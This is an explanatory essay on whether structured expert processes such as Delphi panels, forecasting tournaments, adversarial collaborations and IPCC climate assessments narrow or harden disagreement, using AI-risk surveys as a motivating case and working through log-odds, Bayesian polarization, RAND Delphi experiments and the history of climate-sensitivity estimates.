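# Do formal assessments narrow or harden expert disagreement about AI risk?

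## What it means for disagreement to narrow or harden

Formal assessments of AI risk are processes with fixed rules for collecting, exchanging and reporting expert judgments. Governments and researchers have set up several kinds, partly in the hope that experts who exchange arguments in an orderly way will come to agree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the loss of human control over AI systems, among other dangers. They cautioned that experts' views on how likely this is vary widely, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Readers will want to know whether more discussion would bring the experts together or whether the division will last. Where experts report agreement, readers need to know what they agreed to.

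Formal assessments of AI risk commonly take four forms. In an international report, a chair and a writing team summarise the research under a mandate from governments, and outside reviewers comment on drafts. In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for defined events and the organisers score them on accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which left specialists and generalist forecasters far apart on AI, also rewarded persuasive argument, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly choose a way to locate or test their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial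 collaboration on AI risk* describes one from 2023, in which 22 people spent eight weeks looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answer would change someone's view of the larger question.

Disagreement narrows when experts' beliefs are closer together after a process than before it. It hardens when their beliefs move further apart, when they keep their positions and grow surer of them, or when the field splits into camps with rival reports. Text agreement, the acceptance of a shared document, doesn't require anyone to change a belief. A committee can choose wording loose enough for both sides, leave out the contested number, or record that opinions differ. Someone who puts the probability of loss of control at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign a statement that views vary widely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in a disclaimer that their report does not necessarily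 represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments behind it.

People can also come to understand the other side's reasons without moving towards its conclusion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponent had shifted. About 34% reported some updating of beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar in that last group had learned when their own intuition holds and when their opponent's does. These answers are recollections rather than forecasts taken before and after, so they cannot show how far anybody moved. But they suggest that counting only the people who changed sides would miss much of what participants learn.

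### Measuring a gap

The gap between two groups is the distance between their median forecasts, commonly measured in percentage points or log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and log-odds approach minus infinity as p approaches zero.

The choice of unit can reverse the verdict. Here is an invented case in which two groups forecast the same catastrophe twice:

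| | Worried group | Sceptical group | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 2% | 18 | 2.51 |
| After | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 3.10 |

Both groups have lowered their estimates of the risk. The gap between them has nearly halved in percentage points, so by that measure the experts are converging. In log-odds, however, the gap has grown by almost a quarter, because the worried group cut its odds by a factor of a little over two while the sceptics cut theirs by a factor of four.

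Neither unit is the correct one for every purpose. A minister who multiplies the chance of a disaster by its cost should care about percentage points, since a fall from 20% to 10% removes far more expected harm than a fall from 2% to 0.5%. Log-odds are better for asking how much evidence it would take to bring the groups together. The reason lies in Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

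odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating a belief multiplies its odds by this ratio. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, so evidence moves everyone who assigns it the same likelihood ratio by the same distance, wherever they started. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) plot changes in belief on this scale and cite several studies suggesting that people's sense of uncertainty often follows it too.

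Percentage points understate differences between probabilities near zero. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has multiplied the estimate by ten but moved less than one point. Log-odds exaggerate differences near zero. The distance between 0.001% and 0.1% is 4.6 in log-odds, slightly more than the distance between 10% and 90%, though hardly anyone can tell such tiny probabilities apart by introspection. A careful account of an assessment therefore gives the change in both percentage points and log-odds.

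Medians also don't show the spread, or how widely individual judgments vary within a panel. Ten experts who all answer 10% have the same median as five who answer 1% and five who answer 19%. A common measure of spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the forecasts one quarter and three quarters of the way up the panel's ranked answers. Spread can shrink because people have learned something or, as has long been a worry with Delphi panels, because they have drifted towards the group's answer for comfort.

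One person's uncertainty differs from disagreement between people. Ten experts who all say 50% are as unsure as they can be, yet they agree, while two experts at 1% and 99% are both confident and disagree almost as much as possible. In practice, people confuse uncertainty with disagreement because a forecaster has to express uncertainty as a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difficulty with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say one in six. If asked whether a star could come up, you could reasonably say four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from this kind of ignorance than from randomness. If so, two experts with identical knowledge might give different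 probabilities, and a survey would count the difference as disagreement.

### Why convergence might seem likely

Experts who disagree have often read different papers or misunderstood each other's arguments, and usually nobody tracks who turned out to be right. A process that pools evidence, makes people restate the opposing case and rewards accuracy ought to remove some of the disagreement. A theorem also supports this expectation.

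*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who assess the probability of the same event. Each has a prior, the probabilities held before seeing any private evidence, and a posterior, the probability held afterwards. Aumann proved that if the two people have the same priors and their posteriors for the event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen quite different evidence and neither has shown it to the other.

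A small game shows how this can work. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and Ann and Ben must say how probable it is that the number is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether it is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is 4. Suppose the number is 1. Ann says one half. Ben, who knows only that it is not 4, says one third. Ann already knew it was not 4, so she repeats her one half. Ben can now reason that if Ann had seen the upper half, she would have learned from his answer that the number was 3 and changed hers to zero. So he knows the number is 1 or 2, and he moves to one half. They now agree, though neither has told the other what they saw. They still have not reached the truth, which is that the number is 1 or 4. When there are finitely many possibilities, an exchange of this kind always ends in agreement.

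A Delphi panel or a tournament somewhat resembles this game, since participants see one another's forecasts, or at least a summary, and then revise. But the conditions are demanding, because each person must also be sure that the other reasons by Bayes' rule. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups in which any one member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that honest probabilities are hard to make common knowledge. Organisers can reduce the second problem by publishing everyone's numbers, but they have no procedure for giving people the same prior.

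### How shared evidence can drive people apart

Experts on AI risk seem to start from different places. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. Suppose two such people agree on what each new piece of evidence means. By Bayes' rule, they move in the same direction and by the same distance in log-odds, so the gap between them stays the same on that scale, though it may widen in percentage points. Evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not would take one person from 2% to about 7.5% and another from 20% to 50%, widening the gap from 18 points to more than 42. The gap in points closes only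 after a long run of evidence pointing one way has brought both near certainty.

People can also move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Jern and colleagues prove that two Bayesians can do this only if they disagree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, because they differ on some further matter that affects what the evidence means. For example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

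Their main example concerns the death penalty. Alice gives 80% to the claim that the death penalty deters crime and 20% to the claim that most experts believe it does. Bob gives 20% to the first claim and 80% to the second. They agree that if the expert consensus is right, any one study has a 90% chance of finding the true answer, and that if the consensus is wrong, researchers' bias reduces that chance to 50%. Both then read two studies, one against deterrence and one in favour.

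A split like that has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the consensus is right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is wrong, so Alice and Bob both take it as a sign that the experts are mistaken. But Alice thinks the experts deny deterrence, and Bob thinks they affirm it. For Alice, the probability of the split is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218 if the death penalty deters, and 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1, and her probability from 80% to about 88%. Bob's probability falls from 20% to about 12%. The gap between them grows from 60 points to 75, or from 2.8 to 3.9 in log-odds.

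The case is modeled on a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies and both sides grew more convinced of their views. Two psychologists later wrote that no imaginable rational strategy could produce such a result. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the people in the experiment reasoned like Alice and Bob, only that the data cannot rule it out. To check how unusual their example was, they also drew the probabilities at random. In the structures that allow divergence, between about 5% and 12% of the random cases produced it. Rational divergence is therefore possible but, in these simulations, not the usual outcome, and anyone who uses it to excuse a deadlocked panel should explain which background belief caused the divergence.

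Often that belief is about whom to trust. Alice and Bob's trouble comes from what they think of the experts. CAS LMU's *Polarization and disagreement*, a blog article from a research centre in Munich, argues more generally that small differences over the reliability of sources can grow into large differences of opinion, even when everyone handles the evidence without bias. Trust can also depend on agreement. In the model of *Scientific Polarization* (2017), people become less certain of evidence the further its source's beliefs are from their own. If trust falls fast enough with that distance, two lasting camps form. If the camps still influence each other even a little, the split is not permanent, though it may last so long that this hardly matters. This is a reason to bring opponents together early.

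Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that two people who see the same evidence can diverge on every question they are considering. In one example, there are two policy questions, each with a low and a high answer. One person gives "low" a probability of 5/8 on each question, and the other gives it 3/8. A public signal then reveals only that the two answers match. The first person had given 3/8 to both answers being low, 1/8 to both being high, and the rest to mixed pairs. Ruling out the mixed pairs raises this person's probability of "low" to 3/4 on each question and lowers the other person's to 1/4. An AI assessment could have this effect if it persuaded everybody that two dangers are either both real or both unreal, without settling which. The divergence lasts only if further evidence of the same kind can never distinguish between the remaining possibilities. If it can, both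 people eventually reach the truth.

A headline probability may be a poor guide to whether disagreement has narrowed or hardened. *Change My View?* (2026) summarises a model by Freeborn in which people who share evidence come closer in their beliefs taken as a whole, even while their probabilities for the headline claim move apart. An organiser who recorded only that probability would report hardening and miss the overall convergence.

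Under standard Bayesian theory, hardening is irrational if the person can predict it. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, the theory requires a person's present opinion to match their estimate of their own future rational opinion. A sceptic who joins a panel and can predict that the discussion will make them more sceptical has broken that rule, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but the argument requires rejecting standard Bayesian assumptions.

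### Separating the process from the news

If the gap between two groups shrinks by six points over a two-month project, the discussion may have caused the change, but so may a new AI model, a new law, or a public change of mind by someone the participants respect. Events like these happen in almost any two-month period in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants in the 2023 collaboration did not attribute their changed forecasts to arguments made during the project. Asking participants why they changed their forecasts is useful, but they may not remember or know.

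It is better to use a comparison group of similar experts who give forecasts on the same dates but don't take part in the discussion. Ideally, the organisers assign experts to the two groups at random. If the gap falls from 18 points to 12 among the participants and from 18 to 13 in the comparison group, the best estimate is that the discussion accounts for one point of the participants' six-point fall.

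Projects that recruit people for their extreme views have an even greater need for a comparison group. Some recruits will have given an unusually high or low estimate on the day of selection and would have given a milder one a month later even without any discussion, so the gap closes a little by itself. Experts whom the organisers selected by the same rule but left out of the process would show the same drift, and subtracting it leaves the effect of the process. Dropouts can also distort the results. If the firmest sceptics leave before the last round, the median moves even though nobody has changed their mind, so the before and after figures should come from the same people. Outside events can also hide real narrowing. If a month of alarming news pushes the camps apart, a discussion that is drawing them together may appear to have no effect.

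## Delphi experiments from the 1950s to the 1990s

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that advised the Air Force, developed the Delphi panel in the early 1950s to get a usable answer from experts who disagree. The usual alternative was a committee, and Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, listed common problems with committees: the most talkative member sways the group, though talkativeness has little to do with knowledge; much of the discussion serves members' own interests; and members feel pressure to conform. A Delphi panel guards against these problems by keeping its members anonymous. The organisers calculate the group's answer, usually as a median, so the members never have to agree on one. Organisers still use the method, for example in a large Delphi on COVID-19 and a 272-expert study of AI risk.

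### How a panel runs

Brown explained the procedure in *Delphi Process* (1968) with a simplified question from a RAND forecasting study about what the world's population would be in 2000. The organisers first choose experts based on reputation among peers, years of experience, access to information or self-rated competence, and they may well end up with different people depending on which criterion they use.

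In the first round, each expert writes down an estimate alone and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organisers send everyone the median and the interquartile range. In the second round, the experts may revise their estimates, and they give reasons. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version in which the organisers invite experts whose answers lie outside the interquartile range to defend or re-evaluate them.

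In the third round, all the experts read and criticise the reasons given for high and low estimates. Experts with low population estimates had cited birth control and rising prosperity, while those with high estimates had cited medical advances and better farming. In the fourth round, the experts see the counter-arguments and give their final estimates. The median becomes the panel's answer.

An exchange like this can break one disagreement into smaller ones. By the third round, experts in Brown's example estimated that the death rate would fall from 19 per 1,000 people to between 10 and 17, and the birth rate from 36 to between 15 and 26. They disagreed more about the birth rate, where the range was wider.

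Brown's panel stops after four rounds, whether or not its members agree. Some organisers continue until the answers are close enough together, but under that rule every panel that finishes will have reached a consensus. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of the handbook *The Delphi Method*, edited by Linstone and Turoff (1975), proposed stopping instead when the distribution of answers is stable, even if the panel has settled into two camps.

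### Seven experts and the atomic bomb

The best-known early case appeared in Dalkey and Helmer (1963), *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, about ten years after the experiment, which the Air Force had kept secret. Seven experts took the position of a Soviet planner choosing industrial targets in the United States and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart. After the first, interviewers asked each expert to reconstruct the reasoning behind the estimate, industry by industry.

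The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. According to heise online, the final estimates ranged from 167 to 360, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Brown put the final ratio at about 3 to 1. By either account, the range narrowed by at least three quarters on a logarithmic scale.

The experts came close to agreeing on the number of bombs but agreed much less about how to use them. Brown noted that their lists of targets were quite distinct and had only the steel industry in common. With no right answer to check the number against and no comparison group, Dalkey and Helmer could show that the experts had drawn together but not that they had learned anything.

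### Whether accuracy improves

Brown describes a small 1964 experiment in which RAND staff answered 20 almanac-style questions with known answers. One group completed four questionnaires, with feedback between them. A control group answered twice without feedback. The feedback group reached a closer consensus than the control group, but its estimates were no more accurate. The control group's estimates also converged somewhat because people had reconsidered their answers.

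Dalkey's 1968 experiments were much larger. Paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Their first answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Between rounds, most groups saw only the median and the quartiles. Two groups simply waited before answering again. The table shows how many of each group's median answers moved closer to the truth, stayed the same or moved further away.

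| Between the first and second rounds | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

With feedback, 64% of the medians that changed became more accurate. Reconsidering answers without feedback did not improve accuracy, though each of those tests used only 20 questions. Dalkey thought the gain from feedback was real but modest, and much smaller than the accompanying convergence of answers. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, a summary of the RAND work, Dalkey (1968) reported that the spread of answers fell with every round, and fell most between the first and the second.

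In one of Dalkey's experiments, students with unusual answers explained them and the whole group read a summary, but this produced no gain in accuracy over a control group that saw only numbers. In an earlier experiment that also circulated reasons, the answers were best in the second round and got worse afterwards. But these students were guessing at almanac facts and had little to tell one another. Dalkey cautioned that nobody had tested feedback of hard information, which specialists might well have. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright, people who read others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but when they did change them, they tended to move towards the truth.

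Delphi looked better when compared with ordinary discussion. In one RAND comparison, the anonymous groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the face-to-face groups on 7, a difference that chance could explain. Robert Campbell, whose study both Brown and Dalkey describe, had graduate students forecast 16 economic series. Some used Delphi, and others used whatever methods they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 series and the other forecasts for 2. Campbell then brought the groups together to discuss a few of the series in person. The discussion made most of the Delphi groups' answers worse and most of the other groups' answers better.

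Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from these experiments. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reached a more favorable conclusion. By their count, Delphi outperformed statistical groups, whose members' separate answers are averaged, in 12 studies, did worse in 2 and tied in 2. It outperformed groups that talked freely in 5 studies, did worse in 1 and tied in 2.

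The two later reviews agree more than they appear to, since Rowe and Wright also found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. A structured method probably works somewhat better than an unstructured meeting, and the choice of method may not matter much. However, counting the comparisons in which Delphi did better doesn't show how much better it did. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original concept in important ways, so it is hard to generalise from one to the other.

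### Conformity or learning

If experts' estimates converge a lot but become only a little more accurate, something other than learning must explain much of the convergence, and Woudenberg attributed it to conformity.

Dalkey's data give this considerable support. Students were more likely to change their first answer the further it lay from the median, and the likelihood rose almost linearly up to about twice the quartile's distance from the median. Unusually many students moved exactly to the nearest quartile, the edge of the range that the feedback had marked as normal. In panels where only outliers are asked to defend their answers, moving to the quartile also avoids having to write a defence.

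False feedback provides a more direct test, because panellists can't learn anything true from it. Cyphert and Gant (1971) tried this in a Delphi on the goals of a school of education. After the panel rated one goal below average, the organisers falsely told them it had scored highly, and the panel then rated it well above average. A single item is weak evidence, but it shows that a panel can converge on an opinion its members did not originally hold.

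Defenders of Delphi reply that the people who move are mostly those who know less. On each question, Dalkey divided the students into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. The group's answer can therefore improve even if the swingers just move towards the average and learn nothing about the subject. Suppose the truth is 100. Three informed panellists answer 90, 100 and 110 and don't change their answers. Three others guess 200, 300 and 400, then learn that the group's average is 200 and move halfway towards it. The average falls to 175, which is closer to the truth.

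Movement towards the median can't account for all of the improvement, because the median doesn't change if people move towards it without crossing it, and Dalkey's medians improved. Among students equally far from the median, those who were further from the truth also moved more. Dalkey concluded that the groups had some knowledge that the first round had not drawn out, though distance from the truth had a much weaker effect on how far students moved than distance from the median.

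The defence works only if the panellists who hold out tend to know more. Students who held out on almanac questions did know more on average, but Dalkey tried to use students' ratings of their own competence to pick out a more accurate subgroup and failed every time. On a question that nobody can check, such as the chance of a catastrophe decades away, an organiser has no sure way to tell a well-informed holdout from a stubborn one. The feedback puts the most pressure on the person furthest from the group, even if that person is right.

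### Delphi without consensus

Murray Turoff, an operations researcher who worked in the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, thought consensus was the wrong goal for policy questions. The policy Delphi, which Turoff introduced in 1970, keeps Delphi's anonymity and rounds but uses them to bring out the strongest opposing positions. In a trial on civil defence that year, participants had to circle "should" or "should not" in contested statements, then make the best arguments for the various sides. The sponsor wanted the arguments and didn't ask the group for a decision. From about 70 items in the first round, the participants produced roughly eight times as much material as they had received.

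Participants in a policy Delphi rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and how much they trust it. The scales have no neutral point, but people may decline to judge. Separate ratings reveal disagreements that a single score would hide, such as when two people think an argument is equally sound but only one thinks it matters. The planner J. B. Schneider looked for items that divided subgroups by comparing the average votes of every pair of subgroups and adding up the differences. An item on which three subgroups average 1, 2 and 4 would score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

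In Linstone and Turoff, Turoff writes that people with strong views typically see from the first votes that others disagree, assume those people have misunderstood the problem, and write a few comments to correct them. They don't realise that the other side believes it has valid points too until the third round comes back, and then they start to argue more carefully. Turoff therefore recommended at least four rounds. Some panels move from disagreement to agreement, while others move from agreement to disagreement because the participants discover that the issue is less simple than they had thought. By the standards of a conventional Delphi, the second outcome is a failure, even though the participants may understand one another's reasons far better than before.

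### When like-minded people talk

When people who already lean the same way discuss a question openly, the group often ends up further in that direction, an effect that a Delphi summary would not produce. Psychologists call this group polarization. They studied it heavily in the 1960s, at first as a puzzling tendency of groups to take bigger risks than their members would take alone. One explanation is that most of the arguments people hear in such a group favour the side they are already on. Another is that members want to appear at least as committed as everyone else.

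In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss political questions in small groups. Each group was drawn from one city, and its members recorded their private opinions before and after the discussion. One question was whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). Boulder's average rose from about 9.2 to 9.4, while Colorado Springs's fell from about 5.1 to 3.0. The gap between the cities grew from 4.1 points to 6.5, while opinions within the groups became more alike.

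Delphi's anonymity removes some of the motive for showing off commitment, but it doesn't balance a one-sided set of arguments. If a panel is recruited from a single camp, its members' estimates could therefore converge while moving further from everyone else's.

### What a fall in spread can show

When spread falls, it is hard to tell whether the panel has become more reliable. In Dalkey's data, spread was a useful warning sign in the first round, when the students had not consulted one another. The average error rose in proportion to the standard deviation of their answers, so similar answers were usually closer to the truth.

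After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error than before. The students had all seen the same median by then, so their agreement was partly a product of the summary and no longer independent evidence. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much for the accuracy they had gained. A decision-maker who treats the narrow final range as the panel's margin of error will therefore be overconfident, so published results should report the first-round spread as well. Dalkey also suggested telling each panellist only their own percentile, so that they would know how unusual their answer was without having a number to move towards.

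## Climate assessments since 1979

People often compare the international AI report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988. The IPCC needs far more agreement than a Delphi panel does, because its authors have to settle on a text and governments have to approve every line of the summary. It reviews published research in cycles of several years and does none of its own. It has returned to some questions in every cycle, so readers can follow its answers over decades.

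### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments, observer organisations and the bureau of each working group (the scientists elected to lead it) draw up lists of possible authors. According to Hicks and Ward, the bureau then picks authors from these lists and from other experts known through their publications. The authors work unpaid. Experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The 2007 report on the physical science had 152 lead authors and received more than 30,000 written comments. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who take no part in the drafting. One of their duties is to "ensure genuine controversies are reflected adequately" in the text (IPCC, 2024).

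Governments agree to some parts of an IPCC report more fully than to others. Officials approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line at a meeting with the authors, and a single delegation can hold up a sentence. They only "accept" the underlying chapters. The IPCC (2018) defines acceptance to mean that the material has not been discussed and agreed line by line, but gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. After acceptance, authors may change the substance of a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Line-by-line approval therefore covers only a few dozen pages, and authors have more room to describe a dispute in the chapters, which few officials read.

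No one asks the authors for their own estimates at any stage. The reports can show how the text changed, but evidence about beliefs has to come from other sources, such as surveys of individual experts.

The IPCC has standard terms for describing disagreement. In guidance from 2010, it told authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Three studies that all point the same way might count as limited evidence with high agreement. Authors combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. A reader who sees only "medium confidence" can't tell whether the experts lack studies or disagree about the ones they have. Authors judge the agreement in their field themselves and don't poll anyone to check. A separate scale expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

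### Climate sensitivity, 1979 to 2013

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* (Hausfather, 2018), an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, puts the direct effect of a doubling at a little over 1 degree Celsius. Feedbacks add to it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds are the hardest feedback to predict, because some changes in cloud cover would cool the planet and others would warm it.

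In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put climate sensitivity near 3 degrees, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5. The committee relied on its members' physical intuition and results from only two early climate models. The published range then changed little for more than thirty years.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Width (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
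| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 1.5 |

From 2007 the IPCC labelled its range "likely". In 2013 it moved the bottom of the range back down because studies based on thermometer records were producing low values. One of them, by Alexander Otto of the University of Oxford and 16 colleagues, gave a best estimate of 2 degrees, while climate models and evidence from ancient climates rarely gave values below 2. The IPCC, which had given a best estimate of 3 degrees in 2007, gave none in 2013 and explained in a footnote that the lines of evidence did not agree.

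Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998) that the assessments had helped to hold the range for climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. Modellers had first used climate sensitivity to compare one model with another. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* recounts that the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented the range to governments in Berlin in 1995, at the first conference of the UN climate treaty, and that people discussing policy came to treat it as a measurable property of the planet. Van der Sluijs and colleagues objected that scientists had kept the same two figures while the science behind them changed dramatically, though they didn't accuse anyone of inventing the numbers. They also argued that the stable range was useful partly because modellers and policymakers could each interpret it in their own way.

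Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, rejects the idea that the uncertainty stayed the same. He told Hausfather that Charney's committee knew so little about the climate that its range should have been much wider. On this view, scientists learned a great deal after 1979, but they also learned how unsure they should have been at the start, so the stated range stayed about the same.

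The wording of the 1979 report gives this reply some support. The committee called its margin of 1.5 degrees either way a "probable error", which in statistics marks a range with an even chance of containing the true value. On a bell curve, such a range extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the middle, while a 66% range extends 0.95. If the committee meant the term strictly, its standard deviation was 1.5 ÷ 0.67, or about 2.2 degrees. The 2013 range, read as a 66% range on the same kind of curve, implies a standard deviation of 1.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.6 degrees. The same range would then express nearly 30% less uncertainty in 2013 than in 1979. But the committee may have used the term loosely, and van der Sluijs and colleagues had described just this kind of range, whose numbers stay the same while its meaning changes.

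Individual studies offer a partial check because each team could publish its estimate without anyone else's agreement. Hausfather collected the estimates published since 2000 and found that their average stayed close to 3 degrees and their overall range had probably narrowed only slightly. So the IPCC was probably not concealing a narrower consensus in those years. These estimates provide little evidence about the two decades that van der Sluijs and colleagues examined, and researchers who know the official range may hesitate to publish a result far outside it.

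### What narrowed the range by 2021

Low estimates from thermometer records had kept the bottom of the range down, and after 2013 researchers largely explained why those estimates were low. Some feedbacks start slowly. The Southern Ocean has yet to warm enough to lose much of the sea ice that reflects sunlight, so the warming so far understates the warming to come. Kate Marvel of NASA and colleagues tested the thermometer method on histories simulated by climate models, whose true sensitivity is known. The method gave an average of 2.3 degrees, when the true average was 3.1. It gave 1.8 when the models followed the sea temperatures that ships and satellites had recorded. Experts who trusted thermometers and experts who trusted models had been disagreeing about a specific question, and both could accept the answer.

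Sherwood, Webb, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined evidence from the physics of climate feedbacks, the historical record and ancient climates. They found a sensitivity below 2 degrees hard to reconcile with any of the three. The best evidence against values above 4.5 degrees came from the last ice age, because a planet that sensitive would have cooled more than Earth did.

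If the lines of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule allows their likelihood ratios to be multiplied:

odds after = odds before × physics ratio × historical ratio × ancient-climate ratio

Suppose someone starts with a one-in-three chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 degrees, which is odds of 1 to 2. Suppose also that each line of evidence is half as probable if sensitivity is that high as if it is lower. One line alone would cut the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. All three together cut them to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Three pieces of evidence that are individually weak can therefore rule out a good deal between them. (The figures are invented, and the real calculation covers every possible value of sensitivity.)

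Hausfather, one of the paper's authors, gives the paper's likely range as 2.6 to 4.1 degrees. Removing any one of the three lines of evidence widens this to no more than 2.3 to 4.5. This test guards against a mistake in one line but not a mistake common to all three. Sherwood and colleagues concede that most scientists fully understand only one or a few of the strands, so expert judgment may still play a large part.

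Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, used that opening to publish a response that combined the evidence by a method presented as more objective, as the blog And Then There's Physics reported in *Climate Sensitivity*. With that method and some different data, Lewis got a median of about 2.2 degrees and a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7, which barely overlaps with the other team's range. The disagreement continues, but the calculation has turned it into a list of specific choices about data and statistics that other researchers can check one by one.

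The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity, published in 2021, was 2.5 to 4 degrees, half as wide as its 2013 range. The new range did not simply follow the newest climate models, about 35% of which put sensitivity above 4.5 degrees. It is also not independent confirmation of Sherwood and colleagues' paper, since Piers Forster co-wrote that paper and helped lead the IPCC chapter. The rules for review and government approval were much the same in both years, so new evidence and a better way of combining it explain the narrowing more plausibly than the IPCC's procedure does. The IPCC authors' private estimates probably moved closer together too, given how much the published evidence had changed, but nobody recorded them before and after.

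### Ice sheets and the missing number

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice, which could happen if warmer seas melt the floating shelves that hold back glaciers. The IPCC wrote that too little was known about these effects to judge their likelihood or to set an upper bound. Its 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so a reader who compared only the two ranges could have concluded that the worst case had become milder.

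Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, blamed the search for agreement. They argued that emphasizing consensus directs attention to the expected outcome, that the published numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds, and that the process may exclude or play down more extreme possibilities. They thought that governments, now that the basic science was established, needed a full account of the uncertainty at least as much as another consensus. Michael Oppenheimer, a geoscientist at Princeton, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports.

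A letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC's defenders have a point about openness, since the summary stated the omission next to the figures. It is also hard to tell whether experts can't agree or agree that they don't know. But an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall would have found 59 centimetres in the table and no figure for the omitted effect, which mattered most.

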